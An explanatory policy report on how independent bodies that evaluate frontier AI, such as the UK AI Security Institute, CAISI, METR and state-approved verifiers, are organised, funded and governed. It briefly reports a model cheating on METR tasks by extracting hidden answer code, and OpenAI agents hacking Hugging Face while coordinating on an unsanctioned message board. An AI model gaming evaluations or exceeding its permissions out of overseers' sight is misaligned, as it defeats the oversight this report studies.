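# How to organise, fund and staff independent bodies that evaluate AI safety risks

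## What an AI evaluation body does and what it needs

An AI evaluation body is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or checks its safety claims and practices. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models and publish results, but they also profit from releasing a model early, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind their conclusions. In 2023, governments, charities and private firms began to set up bodies to provide a second opinion.

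### From a model to a published finding

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government ministry, wanted to know whether a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a company's computers without human help.

AISI began work long before the model arrived because it needed a cyber range, a simulated network that an attacker can break into without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an older range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the harder ranges that followed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build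 it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a weak path for models to find.

AISI then ran a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards switched off to measure what it could do rather than how often it would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the network in all 12 attempts, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

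OpenAI released the model within days of the test and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety policy. On 1 December AISI published its finding, which supported that rating, but cautioned that the safeguards had been off and that a misconfiguration had affected the test. The NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their defences. The runs cost little, but AISI had to spend time building a test hard enough to be worth running, and the model beat it the first time it was used. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

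An evaluation can also end without a usable number. In June 2026 the American non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated in some attempts, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted it as success, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, if it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on the long-run trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

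### Tests, audits and investigations

Both of those exercises tested a model, and testing a model cannot show whether managers overruled the safety team. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper recommends that auditors look at the whole company because a model can do harm inside the company before any release, and because thieves can steal a model that passed every test.

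METR has done work of this kind on a narrower scale. In early 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR assessed the argument using the report and non-public material from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could reach this finding about the company's reasoning without showing that the model was dangerous.

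An incident investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. That was too short to settle many of the questions a full inquiry would ask, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

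The three jobs require different people. Zero Energy needed specialists who build and attack networks. An auditor has to read governance records, interview managers and judge whether a security claim is sound. An investigator must reconstruct what agents did from long transcripts, know enough about training to guess the cause, and be available at short notice. Few bodies can keep all of these people on staff. METR, which does some of each job, lists fewer than 30 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary skills.

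### Money, people, access and a route to decisions

An evaluation body needs money for salaries, computing and months of test-building, and the sums are now substantial. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, and AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. AI companies also support METR in kind with free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models, and METR uses a significant quantity of them.

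Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of them that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors.

Evaluators get different levels of access to a model. Those with the least can only send prompts to the finished product, as any customer can. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a version of the model without guardrails. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine training processes and the allocation of computing power as well, and to interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest,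 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

The length of access also varies. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI gave METR seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 that summer and delivered preliminary results six days before release. In nearly every case the developer decides how long access lasts. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

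Finally, someone has to act on the finding. Developers sometimes do so unprompted. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found before release and that developers then fixed. But a developer may hold a veto over what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

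### Four kinds of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. Such influence can have several sources, and a body protected from one may still be exposed to another.

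An evaluation body is financially independent if its income does not depend on the companies it evaluates. METR comes close, since it accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it does receive free tokens from providers. When Adan and colleagues judge who controls an evaluation's resources, they count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR has more secure control over the money for its staff than over its computing.

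Personal independence concerns individuals' ties, such as past employers, shareholdings and the job they hope to have next. Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can cut its budget. But its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of their value to AISI comes from knowing how frontier companies work, but they also have to judge former colleagues.

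Leung also advises the Prime Minister on AI, which raises the question of political independence, meaning freedom from ministers and officials who want a particular answer. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Zero Energy result was not reassuring, and there is no sign that anyone softened it. But if the department's ministers disliked a finding, it would have come from their own department.

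Intellectual independence is the hardest kind to observe. It means that evaluators form their own view of what could go wrong and how to look for it. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, warn that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles, hold similar ideas about AI risk and may end up as a "monoculture". Agreement alone does not prove bias, since people who study the same evidence tend to reach similar conclusions. But an evaluator with no financial ties to developers and no history of working in the industry could still test only for dangers that developers had already named. Conversely, a consultancy new to the field might share few of the developers' assumptions but be paid by the developer it evaluates.

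Adan and colleagues add that an evaluation body needs the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the continuity to keep doing so. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows that Kenya ran a model.

Technical currency here means how closely an evaluator's knowledge, methods and tools match the systems that developers are now building. It declines quickly. METR's task suite gave no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Zero Energy did not stop the next two OpenAI models that AISI tested on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

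Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery. An evaluator who needs access next month may soften this month's criticism, or may come to see things as the developer does. Evaluation bodies are difficult to design partly because the usual ways to keep their knowledge up to date, such as hiring from industry and working inside the company, are also the most likely channels of capture.

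### Who does this work in late 2026

Government institutes do much of the testing before release. AISI, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ten institutes have taken part in joint tests through an international network, though Adan and colleagues found that the members leading each exercise also ran the models.

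Unlike these institutes, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. It buys in some of its expertise. For example, METR has a contract to advise it on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

METR is the most prominent of the non-profits. Its supporters include AISI, so some British government money goes to a private body that examines the same companies as AISI.

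Commercial evaluators include the security firm Irregular. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that the model could endanger real systems, but it observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In AISI's tests, the same model got through a hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be correct, because each evaluator built its own targets and may have meant something different by "hardened". But a government with only one of the results would have a different idea of the danger depending on which one it had. Larger firms are now entering the field. After Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

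The newest type is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a public authority approves to assess AI systems against stated criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list California and Connecticut among the states that have passed laws to create IVOs. This approval, called designation, is meant to help buyers and courts identify trustworthy verifiers.

### Four positions and five questions

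People who want outside evaluation of AI disagree about who should do it, and their views fall into four broad groups. Some would have governments employ their own researchers in scientific institutes, which test models by agreement with the developers. Others would have the state approve private verifiers and withdraw approval from those that do poor work. A third group would rely on developers to invite or hire outside evaluators, because they think only a willing company will give evaluators enough access early enough. The fourth group would give the job to a regulator that employs its own evaluators and can compel a company to hand over information or change what it is doing.

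Five questions divide them:

1. Who pays? The money can come from taxpayers, donors, the company under evaluation or a charge on the whole industry, and each payer may want something in return.
2. Can evaluation bodies hire experts, and keep them, when frontier developers want the same people?
3. May those experts move to and from industry, or does the traffic do more harm than good?
4. How do evaluators keep up with models that may outgrow a test before its builders have finished it?
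5. Must anyone listen to them, or may a developer read an unwelcome finding and release the model anyway?

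## Government institutes with their own researchers

Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI are public research bodies that examine frontier models, but neither can demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. Developers let them test models partly because the tests find faults worth fixing. Governments fund them because officials want information about the technology from a source that isn't selling it.

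### The case for research without powers

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made this case in detail in a costed plan for CAISI in 2026. It argues that competing developers keep much of their knowledge about frontier capabilities secret, and that policymakers get infrequent, sanitised briefings because the government has too few experts to prepare better ones. Private evaluators may not fill the gap, since some important questions have no natural customer. IFP's examples include whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure, and how capable a freely downloadable model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. IFP wants a government team with "the mandate, access, and technical skill to produce answers the market won't".

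Government institutes can also draw on classified information. An evaluator judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. IFP expects CAISI to develop its weapons tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and to use intelligence on how foreign states deploy AI. AISI has similar ties. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A private evaluator can hire people with security clearances, but the government still decides what classified information to share with them.

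The third argument concerns staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. AISI describes itself as a "startup in the government", and much of its work is ordinary science. Its researchers study how to keep control of a system that does not share its users' aims, and how AI changes people's opinions. AISI also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

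Some of the AI industry also wants a public body to measure AI systems. In an April 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than 20 other organisations urged Congress to fund CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a "trusted and impartial" source of technical standards (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association, but no frontier developer signed in its own name.

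A body without powers may also learn things that companies would not tell a regulator. AISI reports that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, and engineers may well speak more freely to someone who cannot penalise their employer. But AISI has never had powers, so there is no way to compare its access with and without them.

The best evidence for this kind of institute comes from developers' own documents. OpenAI published a technical report with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published one with Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, both reports list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Neither institute has legal powers, so powers cannot explain the difference, but money and staff probably explain some of it.

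### How AISI is built

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science department, not a separate legal body. By September 2026 the government departments around it had changed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sat in Cabinet and worked from both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AISI's website still named the older science department.

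Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs the institute, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors. Its advisory board includes national security officials and machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung gave up her full-time roles as chief technology officer and Prime Minister's adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. By October, Geoffrey Irving was no longer chief scientist. The institute has some reason to worry about losing two of its best-known scientists in a few months, because it recruits on the reputation of its scientists.

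The UK's AI Security Institute has grown quickly, from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. In May 2024 it also announced an office in San Francisco, to hire people there and work closely with its American counterpart. Members of its policy and operations teams came from the Prime Minister's office, the security services and start-ups. The institute has priority access to the UK's public research computers, which are part of a programme worth over £1.5 billion.

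Ahead of the October 2026 Budget, the government promised to add to AISI's £66 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the addition at £120 million but doesn't give the period it covers. If AISI received the money in one year, its budget would almost triple. Spread evenly over three years, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60%.

### CAISI on a fraction of the money

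CAISI does similar work to AISI, but Transformer estimated in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI still has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill to put CAISI into law, passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, considers its funding of $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops a new bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

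| Sum | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
| about $15 million | the same, plus half of a two-year government loan | IFP |
| $20 million a year | the bill's authorisation for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
| $26 million a year | estimate for a "limited" CAISI | IFP |
| $27 million | the President's budget request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
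| $84 million a year | estimate for an "equipped" CAISI | IFP |

These sums are not directly comparable, because the bill's figure is an authorisation. It permits Congress to spend up to that amount, but even if the bill passed, CAISI would receive none of the money until Congress appropriated it.

IFP reached its $84 million figure by costing the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had already given CAISI. The largest item, $24.6 million, would pay for developing evaluations and standards. Running those evaluations and monitoring AI progress at home and abroad would cost $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would cover sharing findings, taking part in international standards bodies and dealing with industry, and $3.5 million would cover bringing researchers into government. The remaining $32 million or so would pay for leadership, support staff,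 overheads, outside contracts and computing.

Pay makes up most of the total. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per employee, which it admits is too much for administrators and too little for senior researchers. The limited version would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or industry.

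IFP advocates a bigger CAISI, so the estimate deserves some scrutiny, and one assumption seems to make it too low. IFP expects that a test, once built, can "run for many years before needing major updates", which would free its builders for other work. But a model beat AISI's Zero Energy range at the first attempt. If other tests become outdated as quickly, CAISI would need its test-builders permanently.

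IFP's supplementary funding plan is also in some tension with the claim that a public institute serves no client. IFP supports a separate bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could pay for partnerships and fellowships at CAISI. Public money would still cover the core work.

A larger budget would not make decision-makers listen to an institute. In 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Anthropic's technical staff met CAISI's head, Chris Fall. But according to Transformer, the outcome was decided by a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it.

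### What smaller countries can run

Few countries could pay for an institute on AISI's scale. Adan and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of authority helps show what the others can do, because a country can have one kind without the other. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that a test needs.

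Kenya wrote tasks for the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, but the lead institutes ran and scored them. Kenya has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing on the public record. Poverty is only part of the explanation, because Canada, a wealthy country, also has no documented model runs in any of the three joint exercises. Australia ran its own tests in two of them. The records do not show whether Canada wanted a smaller role.

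Relying on other countries' tools can hide errors. In the agent exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had one but did not control the scoring. The people best placed to notice the failures had the least say over the tools, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that this arrangement caused the failures.

Useful work can still be cheap. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI studied speech recognition with about 20 hours on advanced chips, paid for by a charitable grant. A team at two South African universities built and ran a language benchmark on university hardware and rented cloud machines, with no external funding. Adan and colleagues rate both projects as highly independent. However, neither project looked for dangerous capabilities, and none of the 12 African projects in their sample had documented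 access to an unreleased model. On this evidence, a small country can check how a released model behaves in local languages, or whether it helps with local kinds of fraud, but would have to rely on another country's judgement of whether the next frontier model is safe to release.

In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Whether this help makes those countries more independent depends on who chooses and runs the tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

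By the same standard, AISI itself is only partly independent. It controls its methods, money and computing, but companies own the models and can withhold them.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 that weakness became a practical problem. The Trump administration had been restricting frontier models for months. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

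Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. That same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

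A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted its review to come first so that the United States could secure its own systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations, and said it was working with the government to widen access.

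The first reason is partly reasonable. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a government will want to fix its own networks before the model spreads. But AISI is run by an ally, and its tests can help defenders. The two countries had also signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not prevent the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can now give AISI early access without falling foul of the administration, but they do not have to. A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

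Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had held one back before Politico's story appeared. Critics usually object that an institute like AISI depends on the goodwill of companies and its own ministers. In this case it also depended on a foreign government, and a British minister had to get the access back.

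### What a law could secure

Supporters of both institutes want to give them a firmer basis. Transformer argues that establishing CAISI in law would partly insulate it from politics, make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and help it hire. CAISI has lacked stability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

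A statute that only created the office might not have prevented any of these things. Congress would have to write rules about dismissal and publishing to protect the office's head or its publications. The bill mostly preserves what CAISI does now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects it to let CAISI do something similar, "but maybe a little bit better". Developers and other agencies could still ignore CAISI's findings.

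Legislation can also lock in the wrong details. The bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too, because he did not know what number would be right. The bill leaves open whether CAISI should move out of NIST and orders a study of the question. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, exists to promote economic growth and may not always put safety first.

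A legal right of access would go further, because developers would have to hand over their models even if they didn't want to. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges Burnham to keep that pledge. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

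Such a right might have helped AISI later that month, because the White House had only made a request and a company could have answered that British law left it no choice. But Washington can also issue orders, as its export controls on Mythos and Fable showed. A developer facing conflicting orders would probably obey the government of the country where it has its headquarters, staff and computers. Britain could ban models that AISI had not tested, but the developer might then release the model everywhere else, and Britain would go without the model and still not have tested it.

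The United States has much more legal reach over these companies than the United Kingdom does, so a right of access would be more useful to CAISI than to AISI, although AISI is currently better funded.

AISI could also depend less on early access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Even under a complete ban on early access, AISI could still study fairly recent capabilities, though too late to influence a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI also help set requirements for private British evaluators and develop ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. They warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks.

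### How close to ministers

A legal right against developers would not protect AISI from its own government. One answer is to give it arm's-length status, with its own board. Ministers would set its budget and broad purpose but not direct its daily work. CAISI's experience is a good argument for this, since the administration it is supposed to inform removed its head and restricted its publications.

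The British evidence is less clear. Transformer argues that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, citing AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre and its senior staff's links to the Prime Minister's office and GCHQ. A minister's lobbying also ended the September dispute. If AISI were further removed from government, it might find it easier to publish awkward results but struggle to get anyone to act on them.

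Greater independence would also need stronger accountability to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his Commons committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had waited almost two months without confirmation. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. A separate board would not remove conflicts of interest either. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, operates at arm's length, but Onwurah objected that its chair, Matt Clifford, planned to stay on while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

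Events at the end of November 2026 again showed AISI's closeness to ministers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The next day he told senior MPs that AI might improve faster than people could control it. He cited AISI's finding that AI systems' contribution to their own improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

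This is strong evidence that a research body without powers can reach the head of a government quickly. It is weaker evidence that AISI changed Burnham's mind, because he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. The public could read the letter because he had asked AISI to publish it, and he might have been less keen to release one that criticised his policy. A rule allowing AISI to publish without a minister's approval, with exceptions for national security, would deal with that problem without reducing its access to ministers.

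According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they may decline. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

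## Private verifiers approved by the state

A government that cannot hire enough evaluators could instead approve private ones. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) hope to combine private-sector skills and pay with limits on which evaluators developers can choose.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Politicians would decide what result the regulators must achieve. The regulators would choose how to achieve it and compete for the companies' business. A regulator that missed the target could lose its licence.

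Suppose a government set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. One private regulator might inspect the software, while another might monitor every car on the road. Officials could judge both methods by counting accidents, so they would not have to know in advance which was better.

The approach has several attractions for AI. A private firm can pay market salaries, while a public agency usually needs legislators' permission to do so. Firms can specialise in particular risks, such as biological weapons or hacking. If a firm's methods stop working, the state can turn to a competitor, which is easier than rebuilding a government department.

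The American non-profit Fathom has proposed a version of this idea to state legislatures. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the bill is meant to provide independent checks on whether AI safeguards work as intended, so that the public need not rely on developers' own reports. Fathom's polling found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but Fathom was promoting them and few respondents can have known much about them.

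Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the CAISI bill, said his FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophe while giving companies "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports that bill's audits. OpenAI also backed California's laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It objected that the state was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

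Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best when a government can see whether a verifier has succeeded, for example by counting car accidents. AI-assisted pandemics are too rare for this kind of measurement, and taking away a licence after the first one would be too late. For the gravest risks, a government would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires much more expertise than counting accidents.

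### How a verifier would gain and lose its licence

The most detailed American design is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would put the head of CAISI in charge of licensing.

Congress would set the basic criteria. The audits would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A catastrophic risk would be a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer would have done enough about such risks if the model's expected benefits outweighed them.

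That last criterion would be very hard to audit. A verifier can measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but would also have to put a value on the medicines and software that the model might produce, so two honest verifiers could run the same tests and disagree about whether the developer had passed.

An applicant for a licence would have to submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would get a developer to correct faults, and how it would keep its methods up to date. CAISI's head could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of outside experts could advise on the decision.

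Each large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The developer would have to give the verifier access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier would report any serious limit on its access. A senior person at the verifier would sign the audit report and certify that it left out nothing important.

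The verifier's duties would continue between audits. If a new capability invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell CAISI. The verifier could not stop a release itself, but it would have to refer a case to the Attorney General if a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could then seek a court order and fines of up to $1 million a day.

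CAISI could inspect the evidence behind any report, or order another audit to check the findings. It would have to revoke a licence if the verifier misled it, departed seriously from its plan or lost its independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. These two grounds are closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea because they do not require any misconduct.

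The section establishing CAISI would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so the licensing authority could end about two years after the first compulsory audits.

### What the laws require

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress, but their versions of the design are weaker. As enacted, California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The entries below for Illinois, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

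| Law or bill | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who approves verifiers? | Independence and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | Agency must consider technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control; pay may not depend on results |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may do covered audits | Same agency keeps the register | No auditing one's own work; no staff who worked on the subject for the client in the past 12 months; team must have the necessary skills |
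| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | Nobody specified | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Up to five expert-led verifiers, using risk standards set by the state |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes, every six months for the largest frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Licensed verifiers; CAISI to develop evaluation standards |
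| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Yes, every six months for large frontier developers | Head of CAISI | Proven independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan |

None of these states has enacted the full design. Illinois requires developers to be audited but does not designate anyone to approve the auditors, while California and Connecticut approve verifiers but do not require anyone to use them. The laws could still work together, since an auditor might use a California designation to show that it is competent to work in Illinois.

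Earlier versions of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were more ambitious. In the first, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the body whose certificate was easiest to get.

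Legislators then replaced the Attorney General with an expert commission, and later the commission with the existing agency. One intermediate version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as compliance with state law, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final definition of a covered audit includes only checks of the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can break into a network would probably fall outside this definition unless another law required that test. In court, an audit is now relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

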